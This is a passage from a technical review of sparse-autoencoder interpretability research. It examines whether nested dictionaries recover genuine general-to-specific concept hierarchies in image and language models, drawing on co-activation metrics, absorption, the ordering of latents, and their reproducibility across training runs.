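The effect depends on the prefix being too short, because a prefix with two latents can represent $a$ and $b$ separately without error, and the false parent then loses its advantage. The effect also weakens when the two features occur together much less often than apart, since the third dictionary then has the lowest loss only if the penalty on active latents is very small. Training may not find this solution even when it has the lowest loss.

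An experiment could measure how often nested dictionaries produce parent-child links in data that has no hierarchy. Researchers would generate one dataset with trees and another without, matching feature frequencies and, as far as possible, correlations. They would train the same nested dictionary on each and apply the same rule for linking parents to children. The links found in the data without trees would give a false-positive rate, which researchers need to judge the links found in a language model.

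## Whether child latents bring their parents with them

Even without planted features to show which latent should be the parent of which, researchers can check whether a dictionary's latents behave like parents and children, for example whether a "dog" latent fires whenever a "corgi" latent does. Grandien and colleagues tested this in detail on six types of dictionary, using only image data. The evidence from text is more limited, and most of it comes from dictionaries with a built-in tree.

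### What parents and children should do

Grandien and colleagues require every latent to have a meaning that a person can recognize, every child to be more specific than its parent, and siblings to resemble each other. Their other four requirements concern activations, and each has a formula. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the activations of a parent and a child on an image, and call a latent active when its activation is above zero. Then

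$$\begin{aligned}
\text{implication} &= P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)\\
\text{dominance} &= P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)\\
\text{refinement frequency} &= P(\text{some child is active} \mid a_p > 0)\\
\text{conditional correlation} &= \rho\left(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\right),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks rather than raw values, and covers only the images on which at least one child is active.

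Suppose a parent, "tennis", has one child, "tennis racket", and they have these activations on five images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tennis racket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The parent is active on three of the child's four images, so implication is 0.75. The parent is at least as strong as the child on two of the three images where both are active, so dominance is 0.67. The child is active on three of the parent's four images, so the refinement frequency is 0.75. The correlation over images 1 to 4 is −0.5, meaning the parent tends to be weaker where the child is stronger.

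A good hierarchy doesn't need to score perfectly on all four. For example, a photo of an empty tennis court should activate "tennis" without activating "tennis racket".

Grandien and colleagues measure how specific a latent is by averaging the similarity between the embeddings of the images on which it fires, with the images weighted by activation. A child counts as more specific than its parent if its images are more alike. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos with a known hierarchy, this was true of 94% of parent-child links. However, a latent that fires on an incoherent mixture of images also scores as very general, so the measure cannot distinguish an abstract concept from noise, a weakness that clean labels don't expose.

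### Choosing links by co-activation

Only one of the six dictionary types comes with a record of its parents. For the others, Grandien and colleagues had to derive the links from activations on 500,000 images. For each pair of latents, they computed

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ a_p(x) > 0} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x} a_c(x)},$$

which is the share of the child's total activation that falls on images where the parent is also active. They used a threshold of 0.9 for a link. They then cleaned up the graph by removing small isolated groups and any latent with more than about 300 children, since such latents are often noisy and nearly always on. If "animal" led to "bird" and "bird" to "sparrow", they also dropped the direct link from "animal" to "sparrow".

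This procedure links a parent to a child only because the parent is nearly always active when the child is, so a high implication score in the finished graph is weak evidence about the dictionary. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge this, but they computed the scores on a separate set of images, so the scores do at least show that the links hold on new data.

The selection also hides absorption. If the "dog" latent is inactive for 30% of the "corgi" latent's activation, the pair gets no link, so the failure shrinks the graph instead of lowering its implication score. The size of the graph is therefore a better indicator of this kind of failure than the score, although other things affect the size too.

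Most links are unlikely to be coincidences. With 64 of 6,144 latents active per image, an average latent fires on about 1% of images, far below the 90% needed for a link. The links reflect some real association, but not necessarily one between a general concept and a specific one.

### Six dictionaries on the same images

The main comparison uses CLIP embeddings. The baseline is an ordinary dictionary that keeps the 64 strongest latents on each image. The nested dictionary follows Bussmann and colleagues, with prefixes of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 latents.

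A related design nests the sparsity levels instead. It must reconstruct the embedding from the 64 strongest latents, again from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. It has no fixed prefixes, so it doesn't assign latents to early or late positions. Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models through Geometric Regularization* divides the latents into groups and makes the sparsity penalty differ between groups by a constant factor. The remaining two designs are Muchane and colleagues', which has a built-in tree, and Costa and colleagues' matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time.

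The table gives averages over three training runs. Depth counts levels from the top of the graph, starting at one.

| Dictionary | Linked latents | Parents with children | Maximum depth | Latents at depth 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Group penalties | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
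| Built-in tree | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The ordinary dictionary is the most relevant evidence on whether training produces the hierarchy, because nothing in its objective favors levels. About a third of its latents still ended up in the graph. Its children were usually more specific than their parents, and its siblings were similar to each other. So parent-like latents can appear without nesting, at least in image data. But active parents often fired more weakly than their children, and many fired when no child did. The graph is also not a tree, since a latent below the top level has about 1.5 parents on average.

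The nested dictionary had only half as many linked latents, almost all on two levels. Its co-activation scores were better overall than the baseline's, but a child was more specific than its parent only about half the time. That is a poor result for a design meant to separate general concepts from specific ones. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nesting the sizes reduces absorption but limits co-activation to rather abstract latents.

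Hedging may also have contributed. A prefix of 96 latents is very short, so its latents probably mix many correlated concepts. Such latents fire on dissimilar images and therefore score as abstract on the specificity measure. A dictionary with longer prefixes might do better.

Among the dictionaries without a built-in tree, the one with nested sparsity levels gave the largest and deepest graph. In one example, a latent for birds is at the top, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. But much of the depth may come from near-duplicates. Around 1,700 latents had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning the two fired together on more than half of the images where either fired. Two latents for nearly the same concept can be mistaken for parent and child if one fires slightly more often. Consistent with this, specificity rose clearly from the first level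 to the second but hardly changed further down.

The built-in tree selects one child for every active parent, which guarantees consistent co-activation, but in nearly all of its links the child was no more specific in meaning than the parent. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either, and the top images for one child had no visible theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of the child latents. A tree imposed on a dictionary can therefore satisfy activation implication perfectly even when its child latents have no clear meaning.

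Matching pursuit reconstructed the embeddings best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the ordinary dictionary, but no pair of its latents qualified for the graph. After choosing a latent, it fits only what remains of the embedding, so it is less likely to choose a similar one. When Grandien and colleagues chose links by the similarity of activations instead of the 0.9 rule, the graph contained 504 latents, but the parents were active on only 12% of their children's images. Dominance was still 0.94 because the formula ignores images on which the parent is inactive, so a high dominance score does not show that parents are active whenever their children are.

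### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent latent does not fire when its child fires. Grandien and colleagues also describe a milder form, soft absorption, in which both fire but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. Every method they tested had many parents with a negative conditional correlation, although the average was positive for every method.

In the bird example from earlier, an animal latent along $(1, 0)$ fires at 2 if the bird latent points along the refinement, $(0, 1)$, and is silent if the bird latent points along the whole bird vector, $(0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose training ends between these two cases, with a bird latent along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reconstructing a vague bird, at $(2, 0.5)$, takes 0.63 from the bird latent and 1.63 from the animal latent. Reconstructing a clear bird, at $(2, 1.5)$, takes 1.88 from the bird latent and 0.88 from the animal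 latent. Both inputs have the same animal component, but the bird latent supplies more of it as it gets stronger, so someone reading only the activations would conclude that the clearer bird is less of an animal.

With perfect separation, the animal latent stays at 2 no matter how strong the bird latent is, so a correlation near zero doesn't necessarily mean absorption. A negative correlation is a better sign, but the formula also includes images where the parent latent is inactive, so some of the effect may be ordinary absorption.

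Low dominance is even weaker evidence. A child can exceed its parent because its refinement is longer than the parent's vector. A model's confidence may also be higher for the child than for the parent, as with the racket that could be for tennis or squash.

Grandien and colleagues propose that a dictionary with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one without them, which fits the role of sparsity in absorption.

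### Whether the embeddings or the training is responsible

Grandien and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and on Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that accepts text and images. Gemma-4 is the closest of the three to an ordinary language model, but they gave it only photos, with no text prompt, and read its activations at layer 26 of 35, at the 280 positions that represent patches of a photo. The Gemma-4 results therefore don't show how the model represents the word "corgi", only how it represents pictures.

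The trends were similar across all three models. Grandien and colleagues take this as a strong indication that the difficulties come from dictionary training, not from the embeddings, provided the embeddings contain enough information.

The comparison on CLIP supports part of this. Six dictionaries of about the same size, trained on the same embeddings, gave graphs that ranged from empty to almost six levels deep, so the embedding alone does not determine the depth of such a graph.

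But the embeddings matter too, as the number of linked latents shows:

| Dictionary | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4, image patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 833 | 854 |
| Group penalties | 974 | 465 | 1,096 |
| Nested sizes | 1,012 | 428 | 639 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 |

The graph for an ordinary dictionary trained on CLIP shrinks by a factor of 2.5 when the model is changed to DINOv2, and by a factor of 2.1 when the dictionary is instead trained with nested sizes. The choice of model thus affects the size of the graph about as much as this change of training method.

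The embedding also affects which links appear. In one graph from CLIP, a latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A billiards table looks nothing like a pond, but CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word "pool". The link reflects something CLIP learned, but it isn't a category of things in the world.

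The similar difficulties with three models have two possible explanations. The models could all contain a good hierarchy that current dictionaries fail to extract, or they could contain much less of one, with the dictionaries producing similar partial hierarchies because the photos and training objectives are the same. Telling these apart would require running the same procedure on embeddings known to have no hierarchy. The synthetic tests of nested dictionaries also lack this control.

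### Dictionaries trained on text

Some evidence suggests that ordinary dictionaries trained on text also contain parent-like latents. Part of it comes from tree diagrams that Bussmann and colleagues drew from these dictionaries. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, trained dictionaries on embeddings of whole documents and again saw broad latents split into narrower ones. In an ordinary dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Cao and colleagues found a latent that was active on at least 98% of the inputs that activated each of five other latents, all with related meanings. Nested dictionaries are supposed to encourage this relation, but a single well-chosen parent is little evidence of how common it is.

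Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, measured co-activation across thousands of links on text. They trained four dictionaries together on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent in a larger dictionary receives a parent in the next smaller one, chosen by the similarity of their encoder vectors, except that the 20% with the poorest matches stay unassigned. Training then adds a penalty for each parent,

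$$\left\| f_p(\mathbf{x}) - \sum_{c} f_c(\mathbf{x}) \right\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is a latent's contribution to the reconstruction, its activation times its direction. The children's contributions should therefore add up to the parent's. In 5% of cases, training also replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children.

The baseline is four dictionaries trained separately, with parents assigned afterwards by the same rule. Luo and colleagues found that joint training raised both the chance that a parent is active when its child is and the chance that a child is active when its parent is. They also predicted each parent's activity from its children, counting the parent as active if at least one child was. The Hamming distance between predicted and actual activity was 21.3 with the full method and 29.7 without the penalty. They note that an active child still does not guarantee an active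 parent.

Training directly rewards agreement between parents and children, so the improvement shows that the penalty works but is weaker evidence about how Gemma organizes concepts. In the largest dictionary, joint training explained 71.0% of the variance and separate training explained 71.2%, so the more tree-like dictionary and the less tree-like one fit Gemma's activations about equally well.

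Parent and child latents can also co-activate more easily in this setup than in a nested dictionary, because each of the four dictionaries reconstructs the activation on its own. A parent and its child can therefore both reconstruct the same part of it. A "bird" latent here should contain the whole "animal" component, whereas in a well-separated nested dictionary it would add only what distinguishes birds from other animals.

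Luo and colleagues showed a language model judge examples that strongly activated each parent and child latent, and asked it whether the two formed a valid conceptual hierarchy. The judge accepted more pairs from the jointly trained dictionaries than from the baseline. This is better evidence than the co-activation scores because training did not optimize for the judge's answers. However, the child in an accepted pair is not necessarily a subtype of the parent. In one of their examples, a latent for scientific disciplines has one child for names such as "biology" and "physics" and another for words containing "science", which follows spelling as much as meaning.

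Muchane and colleagues, who worked on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, did not need to measure whether a child latent implies its parent, because their design enforces this. They compared their dictionary with an ordinary one on absorption and on consistency across languages, but their evidence that children fit their parents consists of examples. For instance, a latent for airports has children for US airports, the size of airports and the token "airport".

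These examples are more coherent than the children that Grandien and colleagues found using the same design on images. The two studies differ in data, size (16,000 parents in the largest text dictionary, 361 in the image one) and method, so neither result shows what the other study would have found. In particular, readable examples do not show how many unreadable ones exist.

The examples also show why counting active latents isn't enough. Muchane and colleagues trained a version on Gemma's output-layer vectors. For the word "Queen", a parent latent for "king" had an activation of about 0.53, while the child selected under it was within 0.005 of zero. The design always selects a child, even when, as here, the child contributes almost nothing.

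Cao and colleagues likewise built implication into their dictionaries for layer 5 of GPT-2 small, but they measured how often siblings fire together and found an average below 3%. A parent's children therefore mostly fire on different inputs, unlike many siblings in the deepest image graph. None of the three text studies tests for soft absorption by comparing how strongly parents and children fire, so it remains unclear how common soft absorption is in text.

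### Kinds, parts and topics

Suppose a "corgi" latent fires on 100 inputs and a "dog" latent fires on 2,000, including 95 of those 100. Suppose a "surfboard" latent and an "ocean" latent have the same counts and overlap. If the activation strengths match too, all four co-activation formulas give both pairs the same scores, even though a corgi is a kind of dog and a surfboard isn't a kind of ocean. No formula that uses only the latents' activations could tell the pairs apart.

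Many of the published links are of the second sort. Muchane and colleagues show a "marriage" latent with a child for divorce, and mention a "Bay Area" latent with a child for Stanford. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. Grandien and colleagues include such relations deliberately, since their standard example puts "tennis racket" under "tennis". Their definition is reasonable for organizing a dictionary, but links that meet it are not evidence that a model represents a taxonomy like WordNet's.

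Some parent-child links make no sense. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". It was active whenever any of three other latents was. Two of these were also about time, but the third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired only weakly on the political words, but a test for activation above zero treats weak and strong firing alike. They found a similar false child in a nested dictionary, where the parent was active on at least 98% of the child's inputs.

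Their remedy is a second condition on directions. For each child, they train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which it fires, and use the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ as the child's true concept. The score is

$$\min\left(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\right),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Both latents must contribute to the concept for the score to be high. The time latent scored well with its two real children and much lower with the political one.

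Comparing the parent's direction directly with the child's would not distinguish a child that holds only the refinement from an unrelated latent, because both are nearly orthogonal to the parent. For the bird at $(2, 1.5)$, a probe that found the whole bird vector would have direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The animal latent then scores 0.8 and the refinement latent 0.6, so the pair scores 0.6, the lower of the two. An unrelated parent would bring the pair's score close to zero. An absorbed pair, with a bird latent along the whole vector, would score 0.8, higher than the separated pair, so the condition on directions needs the condition on co-activation to exclude absorption.

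Cao and colleagues report a case that shows why both are needed. One latent's direction matched the "Monday" probe better than the time latent's did, but that latent responded to number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly".

They then sampled 100 parents from each of several dictionaries and counted the links in which both latents were among the five best matches for the child's probe. Links in their tree-structured dictionaries met this condition substantially more often than links in ordinary, nested and matching-pursuit ones. They designed the training objective to satisfy this condition, so some advantage was to be expected, and they acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still violate it. More generally, many links found by co-activation, in nested dictionaries as well as others, join latents with little shared content.

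A pair can pass both conditions without one concept being a kind of the other. If a model's activation for "surfboard" contains an "ocean" component, for example, the probe can detect it and the pair will pass. Researchers could identify some of these cases with sentences that break the usual association, such as one about a surfboard in a garage far from the sea. If "ocean" does not activate on that sentence, it was tracking the topic of the text. If it does activate, the model may still only associate the word "surfboard" with the sea, and researchers would need an outside source such as WordNet to decide whether the link belongs in a taxonomy.

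## Whether position in a nested dictionary matches generality

A nested dictionary could contain good parent and child features and still list them in the wrong order, because its objective rewards features for reducing squared error rather than for being general.

### What earns an early place

Suppose a dictionary already has the right directions, all at right angles to one another, and training only has to decide which block each one goes in. Leaving feature $i$ out of a reconstruction adds an average squared error of

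$$r_i = q_i\,s_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active and $s_i$ is its mean squared activation on those inputs. A feature in the first block belongs to every prefix and never adds this error. A feature in block $b_i$ is absent from $b_i - 1$ prefixes, so the omitted features cost

$$\sum_i (b_i - 1)\,r_i$$

in total. This sum is smallest when the features with the largest $r_i$ fill the first block, those with the next largest fill the second, and so on. Nabeshima's original version re-sorted its latents by nearly the same quantity.

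For example, a parent that is active on 10% of inputs with a squared activation of 1 removes an error of 0.10, while a child's refinement that is active on 4% of inputs with a squared activation of 4 removes 0.16. If the first block has room for only one of them, it should hold the refinement, even though the parent is active two and a half times as often.

The outcome looks even less like a hierarchy if the latent's direction is also optimized. Let $p$ be the parent's unit vector and $c$ the refinement's, so that the activation is $p$ on 6% of inputs and $p + 2c$ on 4%. The eigenvector calculation from the synthetic data gives $p + 1.44c$ as the best single direction, which is about 8 degrees from the child's whole vector, $p + 2c$. The first latent then roughly represents the child and responds more weakly to the rest of the parent category.

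The parent removes more error than the refinement when

$$\frac{s_{\text{child}}}{s_{\text{parent}}} < \frac{q_{\text{parent}}}{q_{\text{child}}}.$$

If the child is present on 40% of the parent's inputs, the parent comes first unless the refinement's mean squared activation is more than 2.5 times the parent's. If the child is present on 5% of them, the limit is 20 times. Rare children will therefore follow their parents in almost any model, and the order is in doubt when a child is common and its refinement has a large mean squared activation. When all mean squared activations are equal, concepts are ordered by frequency, which matches generality only when a concept is compared with its own ancestors or descendants.

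### Principal components

Nesting provably creates an order in a simpler kind of network, a linear autoencoder without sparsity. This network reconstructs its data best when its $k$ units span the same space as the first $k$ principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Any $k$ directions that span this space do equally well, so ordinary training does not single out the components themselves.

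*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2014 result by Rippel and colleagues, who cut the list of units at a random length during training. If the directions must be at right angles, the best solution under this training is the principal components in order of decreasing variance. The best single direction is the first component, the best pair spans the first two, and so on. Each of these spaces contains the one before it, so a single ordered list is best for every prefix.

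The result does not require any hierarchy in the data. Given three unrelated measurements with variances of 3, 2 and 1, the objective orders them by variance, even though the first is not the parent of the second.

Variance and generality agree when broad contrasts vary more than narrow ones, as in the word-similarity tables that Nava and Wyart analyzed. But variance also depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. Ignoring the normalization steps in real models, multiplying the component along one refinement by 3 and changing the next layer's weights to divide it by 3 would leave the outputs unchanged. Yet the refinement would then remove nine times as much error and could move to an earlier block. So what the model computes does not by itself determine a latent's position.

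*SAE++* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses the linear case to describe a further risk. An early direction may remove a lot of error without having a meaning that a person would recognize, and every later prefix must then include it. The analysis measures the squared distance between the space that a prefix spans and the space that the intended concepts span. Each meaningless direction adds at least 2 to this squared distance for every prefix that contains it. In the five-prefix Gemma dictionary, such a direction would add at least 10 in total at position 100 and at least 2 at position 40,000. The theorem assumes that such directions exist and does not show that training moves them to the front. The very frequent latent in which Cao and colleagues could find no meaning is a plausible candidate, since its frequency alone would help it toward an early position.

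### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

The best evidence that nesting recovers something in the model comes from a test whose answers do not depend on the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained linear probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 to find directions for a word's first letter. They then found the latents matching each letter and measured how often absorption occurred.

With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one with the same activation rule. The nested dictionary also needed only one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary one. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% compared with 72%.

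The nested dictionary's latents match directions that the probes had found separately, which we would not expect if the nested objective had invented general concepts unrelated to Gemma. At least for spelling, the general feature exists in the model, and Chanin and colleagues showed that the model uses it when they edited the "short" latent in an earlier layer. Nesting lets a single latent represent that feature without missing some of the words it applies to.

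The test gives less evidence about order. Bussmann and colleagues computed the score with all the latents available, so a first-letter latent would score as well in the third block as in the first. The hierarchy also has only two levels, letters and words, and a first letter such as S is common enough to get an early position through frequency alone. A general concept that is rare or weakly represented would be a harder test, because placing its latent early would do little to reduce reconstruction error.

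A smaller example comes closer to the usual idea of a concept hierarchy. In the TinyStories model, ordinary dictionaries had a latent for female words that left out "Lily" and "Sue". A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had a latent for female names that included both, as well as a separate latent for each. The researchers picked out this one family of latents, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but not how common it is.

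### Species in photographs

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) tests whether position follows a known taxonomy, using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labeled by species. Pach and colleagues trained a nested dictionary on image embeddings and set its prefix lengths to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset.

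For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most. For every pair of these images, they found the depth of the lowest taxonomic group that the two species share, then averaged these depths. An average depth of 1 means the images typically share only a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class, 4 an order and 5 a family. The last column of the table gives a separate score for how visually similar a latent's images are, based on another image model.

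| Prefix length | Rank it copies | Average depth of the latents added | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 16 | phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 69 | class | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 359 | order | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 1,536 | family | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with level and that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with the human one. Later latents are generally more specific, but the first three are deeper than the next thirteen, and the third and fourth levels are nearly equal in depth. In a dictionary that followed the taxonomy, depth would rise from about 1 to about 5, but here it stays between 2.92 and 4.06.

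The measure may cause part of the compression. A latent for all animals could fire most strongly on sixteen similar birds and look like a latent for birds, so looking only at the strongest images makes general latents seem too specific. The three latents at the front are also too few to give a reliable average.

Another problem is that Pach and colleagues copied the prefix lengths from the taxonomy, so the number of concepts at each level was built into the dictionary. In this test, they report no comparison with other lengths or with an ordinary dictionary whose latents are sorted by how often they fire. Rare latents will tend to have more similar top images in any dictionary, so sorting by frequency might produce much the same trend. The result is also hard to reconcile with Grandien and colleagues' findings on photos, where the children in a nested dictionary were more specific than their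 parents only about half the time.

### What changes when the training changes

If the levels belong to the language model, they should not depend much on the details of the dictionary's training. Bussmann and colleagues varied several of these details in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, each trained on 200 million tokens. The table compares each variant with their standard version, which has five equally weighted prefixes. Prediction quality is how well Gemma predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its own activations. Bias removal tests whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as the one between nurses and women.

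| Change to the training | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on the longer prefixes | prediction quality | absorption, bias removal |
| Three prefixes | prediction quality | absorption, bias removal |
| Ten prefixes | absorption, slightly | prediction quality, readability of the latents |
| No influence of later reconstructions on earlier latents | absorption, when few latents are active | prediction quality, probing, bias removal |
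| Random prefix lengths | nothing clear | probing and bias removal, slightly |

Using fewer prefixes makes the nested dictionary more like an ordinary one, as does putting heavier weights on the longer prefixes. It also makes the shortest prefix longer. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the shortest prefix has 384 latents when there are ten prefixes, 2,048 when there are five and 8,192 when there are three. The poorer readability with ten prefixes is to be expected from hedging, since 384 latents have to cover everything in the text.

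No number of prefixes stands out as making the dictionary's levels match Gemma's. Bussmann and colleagues chose five as a reasonable compromise between the scores and consider the exact number uncritical. That is a sensible way to pick a tool, but it makes the number of levels in the published dictionary the researchers' choice. However, these experiments compare benchmark scores and do not follow individual concepts, so "animal" could come before "bird" in every variant without the table showing it.

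Firing frequency shows the effect of position more directly. In a nested dictionary with 36,864 latents, an average token activates about 32 of them, and about 22 of those are among the first 2,304. A typical latent in the first block is active on roughly 1% of tokens, and a typical latent in the last block on roughly 0.02%, about sixty times less often. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to the early latents being used in several reconstructions. The gradient also fits a real hierarchy, since general concepts should be active more often than specific ones. But it would look much the same if the early latents were merely common, such as latents for commas or the word "the".

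How training treats inactive latents also affects what ends up at the front of the dictionary. Training usually revives latents that never fire by teaching them to reconstruct the full dictionary's remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this error is a poor target for an inactive latent among the first 128, because a short prefix leaves much larger and different errors. In their synthetic data, giving each prefix its own loss term for reviving inactive latents improved the nested dictionaries, especially when few latents were active.

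The objective also sorts latents into blocks for the chess model, but nesting brought no clear gain there. The gains on first letters in Gemma therefore presumably depend on some hierarchy in its activations.

### Whether latents keep their places across runs

Retraining a dictionary from different random starting values shows which parts of its order are accidental. Even without nesting, many latents do not reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), about 35% of one dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of eight others trained on the same data in the same order. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across runs.

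Wang and colleagues measured the order itself. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using nine starting points for each design, and paired up the latents of every two runs by the similarity of their decoder directions. If latent $j$ in one run is paired with latent $\mu(j)$ in the other, their score is the rank correlation between the two positions,

$$\mathrm{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (j - \mu(j))^2}{K(K^2 - 1)},$$

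where $K$ is the number of latents. The score is 1 if the order is the same in both runs and about 0 if the positions are unrelated.

For a nested dictionary with fixed prefixes, the score was close to 0 within the first 128 latents, which form a single block, and about 0.5 for longer stretches of the list. The objective does not distinguish between latents in the same block, so a score near 0 is expected there, and the score over the whole list could not reach 1. A first block of 128 latents out of 4,096 matches the proportions of the standard Gemma dictionary. With blocks in those proportions, two runs that agreed on every latent's block, but not at all on the order within blocks, would score about 0.83.

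A score of 0.5 therefore means that the runs agree considerably on levels, but far from completely. Some of the disagreement must come from latents with no real counterpart in the other run, since the procedure pairs them anyway.

Wang and colleagues also trained a stricter version in which every latent ends a prefix, so that each position has a meaning. Its order was more consistent, scoring almost 0.8, and its early directions were more reproducible, although the later ones were less so. This is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it does not make the order more faithful to the model, because a stricter rule for sorting by error would give more repeatable results on any data.

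Their artificial data contain 100 features in 80 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, but none is the parent of another. The strict version still learned an order from front to back whose correlation with the true frequencies was 0.73, so at least for this version, such an order can appear without any hierarchy. The nested dictionary with five fixed prefixes reached only 0.12, but it also recovered the features poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.5 to the true directions, so its low correlation is weak evidence of how it would order features it had recovered well.

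All the features in that data have the same distribution of strengths, so more frequent features remove more error. The accompanying theorem on recovering features in order also assumes that the true order is by frequency. But in the example with errors of 0.10 and 0.16, the rarer feature should come first.

Shared starting values can also make an order look more stable than it is. In Pythia-70M, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of dictionaries on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. When both dictionaries had the same starting values, the strict version's order agreed almost perfectly over the full list. The researchers suspect this is because its later latents hardly move during training. With different starting values, the scores were about 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the texts differed than when they were the same, so the order depends somewhat on the text collection as well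 as on the model.

Short training, by contrast, can make latents look less stable than they are. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of the assessed latents in ordinary dictionaries reappeared in another run after 50 million tokens of training, and 76% after a billion. The Pythia comparison used dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens. Longer training might have produced more matched latents and higher agreement on order.

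Grandien and colleagues trained each of their image dictionaries three times and found that the numbers of links and parents barely changed between runs. For the nested dictionary, the number of parents was 99, give or take 2. Different latents could be parents in each run even when the counts are similar, so this is weaker evidence than matching the latents one by one.

### Telling the model's order from the objective's

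*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that nesting "supplies a hierarchy in advance" but does not establish that the model uses it. Repeated runs cannot answer this objection, because the variances in the activations are the same in every run and would produce a similar order each time.

In every model, the objective orders latents by how much error they remove, but how often this order agrees with generality can vary between models. Researchers could measure that agreement without training a dictionary. For each parent and child in WordNet, they would estimate the directions of the parent and of the refinement in the layer of interest, calculate $r$ for both, and count the pairs in which the parent's value is larger. If the parent's value is larger in nearly all pairs, an early position is a reasonable sign of generality in that layer. The exceptions would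 be worth looking up in a trained dictionary, where the child would probably come before its parent or a latent would mix the two.

Random vectors with the same mean and covariances as Gemma's activations could provide a baseline for the order. They have the same principal components as the activations but contain no parents or children, so they could also be used to estimate the false-positive rate for parent-child links, which the synthetic tests don't measure. Wang and colleagues' artificial features are a step in this direction, though they test only the order and not the links.

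The invented creatures of Sobotka and colleagues would allow a more realistic comparison. One could train the same kind of nested dictionary on two models, one that learned the creatures' shared properties and one trained without those properties, keeping the frequency of every name equal. General latents for groups of creatures should appear only in the first model's dictionary.

A language model with random weights has not learned that sparrows are birds, but it receives the same words at the same frequencies as a trained model. A dictionary for such a model could place common words before rare ones, but it should not make "bird" the parent of "sparrow", because the random vectors for different birds have nothing in common.

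*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes this control for ordinary dictionaries. A large share of the latents from a trained GPT-2 reappeared in other runs, but that share fell sharply when the model had random weights. Reproducible latents therefore depend on what the model has learned, which is encouraging for dictionaries in general. The experiment did not use nested dictionaries, so it does not show whether their order would also collapse with random weights.

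Changing the prefix lengths will always move some concepts from one block to another, so a concept's block number can't be a property of the model, though the relation between two concepts could be. If "animal" is more general than "bird" in Gemma's own representation, no choice of boundaries should put "bird" in an earlier block. One could check this by matching latents across Bussmann and colleagues' dictionaries with three, five and ten prefixes and following known pairs of concepts. The equivalent check on iNaturalist would be to repeat the depth test with prefix lengths that ignore the taxonomy. If depth rises just as much, copying the taxonomy's counts made no difference, and if the trend disappears, much of the result came from those counts.

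Of these tests, only changing the activations and observing the output bears on what the model computes. Bussmann and colleagues did something related when they switched off the latents tied to one class and measured how far the accuracy of that class's classifier fell compared with the classifiers for other classes. The effects were clearly more selective with nested dictionaries than with the other dictionaries. However, the classifiers are separate from the language model, so the test does not directly measure what the model computes. The classes are also alternatives to one another, so the test shows that latents isolate concepts but not that they do so at different levels of generality.

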